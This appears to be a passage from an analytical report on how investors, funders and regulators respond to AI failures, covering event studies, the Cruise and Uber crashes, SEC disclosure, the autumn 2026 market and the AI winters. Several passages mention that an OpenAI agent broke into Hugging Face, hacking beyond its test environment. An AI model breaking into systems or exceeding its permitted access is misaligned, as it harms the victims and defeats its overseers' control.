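A company loses little when customers disapprove of it but keep using its products. Investors may be less forgiving. A fall in the share price doesn't directly take cash from the company, because investors trade existing shares among themselves. But it hurts the company when it wants to sell new shares or pay staff with them, and it makes managers who own shares poorer. A company without listed shares depends on a parent company or private backers, who can refuse to fund it for another year.

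The effect of investors leaving after an accident depends on where they move their money. Someone who sold General Motors shares after the Cruise crash and bought shares in Alphabet, Waymo's parent, left one company but stayed in self-driving cars. Someone who moved the money into chatbots left the sector but stayed in AI, and someone who bought government bonds left AI altogether. Moving money from Cruise to Waymo rewards the company with the better safety record, but if investors leave the whole sector, that company loses investment because of its competitor's accident.

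### How an event study works

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an *event study*, which estimates how far a share price moved beyond what the movement of the whole market would explain. The unexplained part is the *abnormal return*. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula, with fines on banks as its example:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return (its percentage change in price) on a given day, and M is the market's return that day. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a β of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5 percent when the market falls 1 percent. α (alpha) is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move.

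Researchers estimate α and β from a period before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies companies that became eligible for certain stock indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days beforehand. Stopping 30 days early keeps the effect of any last-minute rumors out of the estimate. The *cumulative abnormal return* is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose newspapers report that a hypothetical company's chatbot has been giving dangerous medical advice. The company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5.

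| Day | Market | Share | Expected (1.5 × market) | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | +0.4% | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.1% |
| Day of the news | −2.0% | −5.5% | −3.0% | −2.5% |
| Day after | +0.6% | +1.3% | +0.9% | +0.4% |

The daily changes in the share price add up to −3.7 percent, but the market accounts for 1.5 points of that fall, so the cumulative abnormal return is −2.2 percent. If the company was worth $50 billion and nothing else affected its share price that week, the news cost shareholders about $1.1 billion.

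Because an event study subtracts the market's movement, it can show that investors singled out one company but may miss a retreat from AI as a whole. If a frightening failure lowered every AI company's share price, and those companies made up much of the index, the market return would fall too and the abnormal return would look small.

The method also works well for only one of the five main cases, Tesla, so most of the evidence comes from less famous failures. Uber did not list its shares until May 2019, almost fourteen months after the death in Tempe, and OpenAI is still private. Cruise was a small part of GM, and Microsoft's 2016 experiment with Tay was tiny for a company of its size.

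### What investors did after AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) used an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and failures in later years did more damage than earlier ones. The damage may have grown because investors now take AI failures more seriously, or because companies depend more on AI, so the same fault threatens more of their income.

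Song and colleagues also compared types of failure and found that inaccurate results had the largest effect on share prices, followed by safety problems, breaches of privacy and unfairness. If this order is right, shareholders give a company more reason to correct wrong answers than to prevent injuries or discrimination. This makes sense for shareholders, because wrong answers drive away paying customers, while unfair decisions often hurt people who were never customers.

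*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied five American firms and found a much larger loss, with an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 percent after AI incidents. With only five firms, one very large loss could account for most of that average. For example, if four firms lost 5 percent each and the fifth lost 85 percent, the average loss would be 21 percent.

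Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without them. The incidents may have caused those problems, or firms already short of money may have tested their software less carefully and so had more incidents.

The estimated spillover to the rest of the financial industry was 0.13 percent over three days. In an industry worth $5 trillion, that would come to $6.5 billion, possibly more than the failed firm itself lost. But unrelated financial news could also have caused a percentage change this small.

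#### A warning from cyberattacks

Economists have studied investors' reactions to cyberattacks for much longer, and most have concluded that attacks reduce a company's value. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, tested that conclusion on 119 North American companies that suffered cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over the three days around an incident was about −0.89 percent, and losses across all the incidents totaled $277 billion. An ordinary statistical test put the probability of an average return this low arising by chance well below 1 percent.

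Celeny and colleagues then corrected the test for two problems. A company's share price varies more when there is big news about the company, so relying on its variation on quiet days makes the estimate look too precise. Companies that suffer cyberattacks also tend to resemble each other, and their share prices move together, so a hundred incidents contain less independent information than a hundred unrelated events would.

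If 120 price changes have an average correlation of just 0.025 with one another, the true margin of error is about twice what a researcher would get by treating them as independent. Researchers who make this assumption underestimate the margin most when many incidents happen at the same time or in the same industry.

After the corrections, the estimated overall loss was still about 0.89 percent, but it was no longer statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Some narrower results remained significant, with companies losing an average of 1.3 percent of their value after data breaches and 5.21 percent after incidents at health companies. Testing many subgroups will produce some large effects by chance, so these figures also need confirmation.

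Because the average loss from a cyberattack can disappear after a correction, the AI studies call for caution, and a result from five firms deserves little weight. Song and colleagues' study of 120 failures is better evidence, but its comparisons between types of failure and between years use smaller groups.

Investors may also get used to a kind of failure. Celeny and colleagues describe earlier research in which security breaches hurt share prices less after September 2001 than before. They looked for a trend in their own, more recent data and found none. The growing losses that Song and colleagues found could similarly be temporary, while investors learn about AI.

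Three days may be too short to see whether investors reward a company for improving. Celeny and colleagues describe research by Jensen and Paine on American cities hit by ransomware, which locks up computer files until the victim pays. The interest rates on the cities' bonds didn't change noticeably in the first 30 days. Over the next two years the rates gradually fell, while the cities spent more on information technology. Jensen and Paine concluded that the spending had made the cities safer to lend to. If they were right, lenders rewarded better safety practices after an attack, although a city's borrowing costs also depend on many other things.

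Any study of AI failures also depends on which failures its authors can find. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) searched financial regulators' websites and found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems since 2010. None of the 20 appeared in four prominent AI incident databases, so a researcher who relied on those databases would have missed failures that cost investors money directly.

### Where the money in self-driving cars went

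Large private investments give a clearer picture of the self-driving sector than share prices do, because each one is a deliberate decision to fund a particular company.

| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Uber test car kills Elaine Herzberg | |
| May 2018 | SoftBank's Vision Fund agrees to invest in Cruise | $2.25 billion |
| October 2018 | Honda agrees to back Cruise | $2.75 billion |
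| April 2019 | Toyota, Denso and SoftBank's fund agree to invest in Uber's self-driving unit | $1 billion |
| December 2020 | Uber transfers the unit to Aurora and invests in Aurora | $400 million |
| October 2023 | Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian | |
| October 2024 | Waymo raises new capital | $5.6 billion |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | |
| February 2026 | Waymo raises new capital | $16 billion |

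The death caused by an Uber test car did not drive investors out of the sector. SoftBank and Honda both committed money to Cruise afterward, SoftBank only ten weeks later, when AAA's polls showed that public fear had just jumped. SoftBank agreed to pay $900 million at the start and the rest when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial service, and Honda spread $2 billion of its contribution over 12 years.

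Investors also stayed with Uber's self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Thirteen months after the crash, the 2019 investment valued the unit at $7.25 billion. Mathews (2024) writes in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that Uber never regained trust. But Uber kept the unit for almost three years after the crash, and gave it up while trying to become profitable in a year when the pandemic had cut demand for rides. Cost seems to explain that decision at least as well as the crash does.

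Uber stopped paying to develop self-driving technology itself but stayed in the sector. It took a stake in Aurora, and by the end of 2024 it was preparing to offer rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

After the Cruise crash, the difference in funding between Cruise and its main rival, Waymo, was much sharper. GM cut Cruise's budget by $1 billion, while Waymo raised $5.6 billion a year after the crash, about six weeks before GM gave up on Cruise. Waymo's 2026 round valued it at $126 billion. Alphabet supplied part of the money in both rounds, so the totals overstate how much outside investors contributed, and the wider AI boom had made capital easier to find. Waymo might have raised even more without the crash, but rounds this large show that investors were not fleeing the sector.

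### Why GM gave up on Cruise

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016. By December 2024, the business had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue, KQED reports. GM attributed its exit to increasing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the service, and it did not blame the crash.

There is good evidence that cost mattered, even though a company has an obvious motive to leave an embarrassing accident out of its explanation. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, two years earlier, although Argo had had no accident like Cruise's. Ford said it saw no path to profit for several years. Richard Bishop, a robotaxi industry consultant, thought Cruise could have built a large fleet, but told Mathews that profitability was "just way out there with a lot of uncertainty".

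Cruise had also stopped attracting outside money before the crash. SoftBank sold its stake back to GM in March 2022. Cruise hadn't signed a partner for about three years when GM's finance chief said in March 2024 that the company was considering new partners (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors has sliced Cruise’s budget by $1B*). By then Cruise's losses had reached $9.2 billion.

The crash still made Cruise's finances worse. Cruise had planned to earn $1 billion a year by 2025. Instead it grounded its fleet, lost its California permit and replaced almost all its senior managers. In 2024 it brought in little revenue and cost GM $1.3 billion. Waymo expanded that year while Cruise could not, so the crash caused some of the competition that GM complained about.

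GM probably would have faced the same decision eventually, but the crash seems to have brought it forward by adding a year of costs and making the business harder to defend. GM executives said for more than a year that Cruise would return to the roads, which suggests that the accident alone did not determine the decision.

GM's shares rose about 3 percent after it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. GM was worth about $57 billion, so the rise added roughly $1.7 billion to its value, more than the $1 billion or so it expected to save each year. Investors who were glad to stop paying for robotaxis may have cared little about what caused the exit.

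A crash can put a company out of business if it is already losing too much money, while one with a rich parent company may survive a worse crash. Because the penalty depends on a company's finances as well as its carelessness, investors are an unreliable source of pressure for safety.

### What companies tell investors

Investors can react only to failures they know about. Companies with shares on American exchanges must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the shares. Harm to other people counts as a material risk only if it may cost the company money.

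*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024, but many of the statements were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

A company can mention a risk in its filings without reporting an accident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared incidents from three public databases with the filings of the companies that had supplied or used the AI. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and checked a sample against a human's classifications. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the harm.

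In half of those cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla, whose research Allmendinger and colleagues cite, also found that companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in their filings.

Companies rarely seem to revise their warnings after something goes wrong. In 1,049 cases, the company hadn't previously disclosed the type of risk involved. It added that risk to its next filing or reported the incident in only 99 of those cases (about 9 percent).

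Disclosure also depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings already warned of that kind of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, but the filings did not warn of that kind of harm.

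The result partly depends on how narrowly researchers define a match. If a warning about any AI harm counts as a match, the share of incidents without a warning falls from half to 26 percent. But an investor who reads that AI "may cause harm" learns almost nothing about which product is dangerous.

Companies have a financial reason to issue broad warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk, possibly because investors had already allowed for it. But if a warning limits the fall in share price, cautious lawyers will advise every company to include one, whether or not the company faces the risk. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after the SEC issued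 guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure.

More precise disclosure can improve safety. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding AI risks to existing filings and point to a 2023 SEC rule that requires companies to report a material cyber incident within four days. A similar rule for AI would let investors react to specific incidents rather than general warnings. But it would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI has no listed shares.

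### The market in the autumn of 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded at the time of the July 2026 breach, so researchers can't use either company's share price to measure how investors reacted. They could look at the share prices of companies with a large stake in OpenAI, such as Microsoft, but would have to choose between the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and the day OpenAI admitted causing it.

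Even if the breach worried investors in AI generally, shares still rose. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6, eleven weeks after OpenAI's admission. The large falls came later, and most had other causes.

The clearest reaction to safety news came on September 14, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 0.6 percent and Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, fell 3.4 percent. Investors worried about whether spending on AI would last. Slower development would mean fewer chip orders, so they had reason to sell Nvidia even if they thought a slowdown would make AI safer. The Nasdaq reached its record three weeks later.

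On November 5, the index fell 5.5 percent after Democrats won the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to fears that politicians would restrict data centers, together with higher interest rates and doubts about the returns on AI spending. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028.

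Stocks next fell sharply on November 20, after reports that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia lost 14 percent and the Nasdaq 5.3 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

The last column below uses a rough version of the event study formula to help distinguish these days. It assumes that Nvidia has an α of zero and usually moves 1.5 times as far as the Nasdaq.

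| Date | Main news | Nasdaq | Nvidia | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Calls for an AI slowdown | −0.6% | −3.4% | −2.5% |
| November 5 | Midterm elections | −5.5% | −9.0% | −0.8% |
| November 20 | Reports of an accounting inquiry | −5.3% | −14.0% | −6.1% |

On this assumption, the market explains nearly all of Nvidia's fall after the elections, while the accounting reports hurt Nvidia in particular. The calls for a slowdown also hit Nvidia harder than the market, but the total loss that day was much smaller. A different β would change the numbers. Nvidia is also so large that its own fall drags down the index, which makes its abnormal returns look smaller than they are.

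Safety fears may have reached the market indirectly, through politics. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) describes safety scares, political defeats, financial trouble and executive scandals as separate problems that came together that autumn. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats were planning many AI bills. Some of those voters may have had the agent incidents in mind, but the objections that investors discussed after the elections were about electricity, water and having a data center nearby. People could have these objections even if AI agents never misbehaved.

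Nvidia's troubles are easier to separate from safety. Its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November amid a scandal, and the shares fell 13 percent that week. Neither his departure nor the accounting inquiry involved an AI system failure.

Anthropic went public during these events. It priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million of them for about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record. The shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that American stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day.

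The sale is strong evidence that the agent incidents had not driven investors out of AI, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. Pandey reports that the company's projected value just before the sale was about $600 billion lower than investors had imagined a few months earlier, so the autumn's troubles may have lowered the price without driving buyers away. The first-day rise also means less than it seems to, because companies often price new shares low enough to make a rise likely. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent the next day to around $89, Xinhua reported, but were still above the offer price.

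Investors might have been rewarding Anthropic because they considered it safer than OpenAI, whose agent had broken into Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, encouraged that reading when he said that commercial success combined with good safety choices would inspire competitors to follow. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*. But Pandey notes that both companies were investigating security incidents, tens of thousands in total, and buyers may simply have expected Anthropic to grow quickly.

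Anthropic expected to raise $107 billion, including the proceeds of a private sale planned for the same day. It had already committed to spending $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the following 12 months.

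## The AI winters and what unmet promises did to research funding

AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had few sources of funding. In the United States they relied mainly on the military, and in Britain on the Science Research Council. If one of these funders lost confidence, a whole line of research could stop.

In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) gives the usual dates for the two AI winters, the first from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. People who warn that an accident could bring on a new winter are comparing it to these two, so their causes matter.

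### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big funding cut came before either AI winter. For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid researchers to make computers translate foreign languages. In 1964 the agencies funded an advisory committee, known as ALPAC, to review the work.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two reasons for funding machine translation research. The research could be good science relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or a solution to a practical need. The committee thought most of the funding had been for practical purposes, so it compared the machines with human translators.

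Human translators were readily available. The US Employment Service had about 500 on its books who wanted work, and its Washington office had no requests for a full-time one. Studies also suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. A translation program therefore had to be very good or very cheap to be worth buying. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none was about to.

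The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996). Researchers kept their interest in the subject quiet because it had become "almost shameful". In 1967, a few projects were still running at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA.

The committee had wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Before publication, some people feared that agencies would read the report as a call to stop all of it, so the chairman, John Pierce, added a statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers. He warned that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers needed to work on a larger scale. In the late 1980s, IBM made great progress in machine translation by applying statistical methods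 it had first developed for speech recognition to 100 million words of legal text. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, tells this history.

### The Lighthill report

AI's founders had promised much more than translation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who ran one of the three leading American laboratories, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this prediction in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

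Britain's most important AI laboratory was Donald Michie's at the University of Edinburgh. Researchers there were pressing for an American computer, and the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill had never worked in AI and spent about two months on the survey. The council published it, with replies from Stuart Sutherland and other researchers, in the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

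Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. He approved of advanced automation, which had practical uses, and of computer models of the brain, which helped psychologists and biologists. He was much more critical of general-purpose robots and programs that imitated human abilities in simplified settings, such as a table of toy blocks. Their builders said this work connected the other two kinds, but he doubted this and therefore questioned whether AI was a single field.

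His main technical criticism was that researchers had underestimated the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. A program that must put five actions in the right order has 120 orders to choose from. With ten actions there are about 3.6 million, and with fifteen about 1.3 trillion. A method that solves a toy problem by searching may therefore be useless for a real one, and faster computers help only a little.

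Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. A conventional automatic system could already land a large aircraft more reliably than a pilot, and regulators had certified it only after seeing evidence that it would fail less than once in 10 million landings. Meanwhile, respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might reach human-level intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. He also cited ALPAC's findings on machine translation, published in the United States seven years earlier, as evidence against AI in Britain.

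An introduction to an archived copy of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Michie's laboratory suffered most. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, describes "cascading impacts" on Michie's research funding but gives no total. Research continued elsewhere, and the government returned to funding AI through the Alvey program in the early 1980s, when several countries feared that Japan would dominate computing.

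Lighthill later denied that he had damaged the field. In a 1982 letter quoted in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), he claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But a month earlier, two other scientists had recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. One of them, Roger Needham, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

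It is also unclear how far the report caused the cuts. Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, officials had lost patience before Lighthill wrote it. John McCarthy complained in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named many authors without citing any specific papers, but this objection would have mattered little if the council had already made up its mind.

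### The American defense cuts

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, had paid for most American AI research since the early 1960s. It gave most of the money to a few laboratories, without holding a formal competition or requiring them to commit to specific results. For example, a computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

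In 1973 Congress prohibited ARPA from funding research that was not directly related to military needs. The agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. According to Haigh, Congress acted because of Vietnam-era worries that the military had too much power over university research. The restriction had nothing to do with whether AI worked, so a laboratory that had kept every promise could still lose its funding if its research had no direct military purpose.

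DARPA's speech recognition program shows how hard it can be to tell whether researchers have kept a promise. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started the program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers settled on 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

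At the end of the first five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully worked out the tests in advance, and researchers and officials disagreed about how the program had handled them. Some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed, and the agency canceled the second phase, which would have been worth $15 million at the original rate. IBM and other companies kept working on speech, and DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984.

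### Whether there was a first winter

Haigh argues that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened, at least as a decline of the whole field. In the standard account, Lighthill exposed AI's failures, other governments began asking harder questions, and the field shrank until expert systems revived it around 1980.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year during the supposed winter, compared with 19 percent a year before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books through the 1970s, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's main international conference in 1977.

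Haigh thinks the story of a winter comes mostly from a few elite laboratories. Their researchers had lost the easiest money and were also the ones who gave keynote speeches and wrote memoirs. A podcast page from TWiT sums up his view as a "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the field grew elsewhere.

These figures measure interest in AI rather than funding, since anyone could join SIGART without a grant. If total funding had stayed level while membership nearly tripled, there would have been about a third as much money per member, and many would have remembered a shortage. AI may also only have kept pace with student interest in computing, since American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later.

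Haigh still makes a strong case against a general collapse. The standard account is right that Michie lost support, that ARPA's favorite laboratories faced stricter conditions and that DARPA dropped its speech program. But it does not establish that AI shrank as a field, or that Lighthill's criticism of one British laboratory caused the American cuts, which the 1973 law explains at least as well. The common claim that AI funding fell sharply in the mid-1970s is therefore well supported only for particular funders and laboratories.

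### The collapse of expert systems

Haigh accepts that there was a winter in the late 1980s, which he describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. That winter followed a boom in *expert systems*, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, their best-known promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional.

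The most famous success was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' computer orders into plans for building the machines. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies and investors were putting about $1 billion a year into expert systems. DARPA had started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising military uses that included self-driving vehicles.

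Some researchers foresaw trouble. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military program failed, every startup went out of business and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow an atomic war.

Customers discovered the faults of expert systems for themselves, without an official committee judging the programs a failure. The programs gave unreliable answers to questions slightly outside their rules, could not learn and cost a lot to maintain. Companies had bought them to save money on experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989. It could easily justify the expense if the systems were still saving $40 million, or nearly $700,000 for each of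 those staff, but most companies had no problem that was worth so much to solve.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed for a different reason. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Senator explains that general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had many more customers and improved faster, so the specialized machines could not keep up. Lisp machines might have lost their market even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

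DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research toward faster numerical calculation. Disappointing results and the Reagan administration's budget cuts both contributed. Attendance at AI conferences had already peaked in 1986. Haigh's later article reports that it fell sharply and did not reach its low point until around 1999, and that grants became harder to get.

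The decline was much less complete than McDermott had feared. Universities kept their AI courses, and software companies sold the same kind of rules under names such as "business logic". DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon later helped developers of self-driving cars. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily during the same years. At an annual conference that accepted only AI systems in actual use, Senator found the word "expert" in six of 30 paper titles in 1989 and four of 18 in 1996. The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies kept using expert systems after investors had lost interest.

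### Whether an accident could bring a new winter

In all these declines, funders and customers left because AI did less than its backers had promised, or because of a law or a cheaper computer. When a system disappoints funders, they learn that it may not be worth buying, but when it causes an accident, they learn that it is dangerous, and it may still be very useful. The Hugging Face breach even suggested that OpenAI's models were better at hacking than their test environment allowed for, and a defense ministry might respond by spending more.

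Senator warns that competition could push companies to release AI before they understand the risks. He expects this to lead to a disaster that kills many people or costs a great deal of money, followed by overly broad regulation and a "drying up of funding" for both products and research. This could happen, but his historical example, the expert systems boom, ended without a disaster. His forecast depends on how governments would react to an accident, and the AI winters offer little evidence about that.

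His figures also show how much the funding of AI has changed.

| | Before the winters | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders of research | A few public agencies | Large companies and private investors |
| Commercial investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |
| Specialized computers | Small numbers, mostly for research laboratories | Mass production by companies such as Nvidia |
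| Use | A few tasks in some large companies | 78 percent of organizations, for at least one task |

Even adjusted for inflation, the 2024 investment was more than 80 times the 1985 figure, although the two estimates may not count the same things. Larger investment doesn't protect the industry, because investors who put in more expect more back. Revenue offers better protection. Michie had no customers to support him when the council withdrew its funding, whereas an AI company with millions of paying users can keep operating after some of its investors leave.

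For an accident to have the effect of the ALPAC report, most of the people paying for AI would have to change their minds at about the same time and blame the technology in general rather than one careless company. The accident would also have to cut off revenue, either because customers stopped buying or because new laws kept products off the market. So far, investors have tended to respond to accidents by moving their money between companies instead of leaving AI.

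A single company can still be as vulnerable to losing a funder as Michie's laboratory was. Cruise had little revenue and one main funder, General Motors, and it closed when General Motors stopped funding it. The largest AI developers have more sources of money, but they have also made spending commitments that depend on investors' confidence.

Political reactions are harder to rule out. The 1973 law shows that legislators can cut off money for AI for reasons that have little to do with its performance, and limits on data centers could do the same today. An accident might add to support for such limits without being their main cause.

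Disappointment still seems the more likely cause of a winter. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Fortune (2025) reported in October that business customers were responding to overhyped promises about AI agents by planning more carefully rather than pulling back. AI companies then raised record sums in 2026, so that round of disappointment did not cause a winter.

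### What the winters did for safety

There is little sign that the winters led to any lasting safety practice. Few AI systems were in use in the 1970s, so there was little to monitor and there were few incidents to report. The best evidence about how funding cuts affected researchers' attitudes to risk comes from a meeting held just before the Lighthill report appeared.

In June 1972, Michie brought ten men, most of them AI researchers, to Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. Powell found records of the meeting in the archives. The group foresaw that people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, that political megalomaniacs might use AI and that countries might compete ruthlessly to build it. They also discussed state monitoring of access to large databases. Later that year, Michie recommended procedures for auditing computer programs, an early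 version of the audits that people still propose for AI.

But the group jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it called for no action. Powell argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding. In April 1971, Michie had planned to discuss only dangers, under a title about the "social responsibility" of researchers. By the time the group met, he knew that Lighthill's report would threaten his laboratory. The title now referred to "social implications", and the agenda gave benefits about as much room as risks.

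Powell says only that the report might have influenced this change. Some of the group had other reasons to wait. McCarthy, for example, expected AI itself to help people choose better policies. Still, a researcher trying to save his funding has an obvious reason to emphasize the benefits of his work. Michie later sought £4,000 for a two-year study of the social effects of AI and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976. The conference never took place because he couldn't secure enough money or participants.

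Work on safety needs funding during a winter too, and Michie could not find the money. This is one episode, but it counts against the hopeful view, reported in Built In's *What Is AI Winter?*, that a winter gives regulators and the public time to catch up.

The later winter may have indirectly harmed safety. When an expert system gave a wrong answer, an engineer could trace the answer through the system's rules and correct the faulty one. As researchers lost faith in expert systems, they turned to statistical methods and neural networks, whose answers cannot be traced in that way. But these methods also spread because they worked much better for tasks such as speech recognition, so researchers would probably have adopted them even without a winter.

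## Whether binding rules follow

Legislators can hurt AI without any accident, as they did with the 1973 law that cut off much of ARPA's university research. After an accident, they and other officials can respond in several ways that news reports tend to call a "crackdown". *Emergency action* temporarily stops one company, for example by suspending its permit. A *binding rule* applies to a whole class of companies and lasts until someone repeals it. *Enforcement* uses existing law to punish or correct a particular company, through fines, recalls, prosecutions or lawsuits, and may leave its competitors no more restricted than before.

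| Shock | Emergency action | New binding rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Autopilot death, May 2016 | None | Federal crash-reporting order, June 2021 | Recall, December 2023 |
| Uber death, March 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's tests after 8 days | No federal law | Safety driver pleads guilty, July 2023 |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits after 22 days | State law signed September 2024, in force July 2026 | Three fines, 2024 |
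| First lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and a companion chatbot, October 2024 | None | State law signed October 2025, in force January 2026 | States sue OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | None | No federal law by the end of November | Federal subpoenas, October 2026 |
| Medicare breach, revealed September 2026 | Government review | Australian laws planned from 2027 | None so far |

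Tay is missing from the table because Microsoft withdrew it within a day and governments had little left to act on.

### Uber and the bill that died

Eight days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's tests on the state's roads. Uber had already stopped testing, so the order mainly affected when it could return, and in May 2018 it closed its Arizona operation. Ducey kept the rest of his policy, including an order he had signed on March 1, less than three weeks before the crash, that allowed cars with nobody inside. Waymo opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

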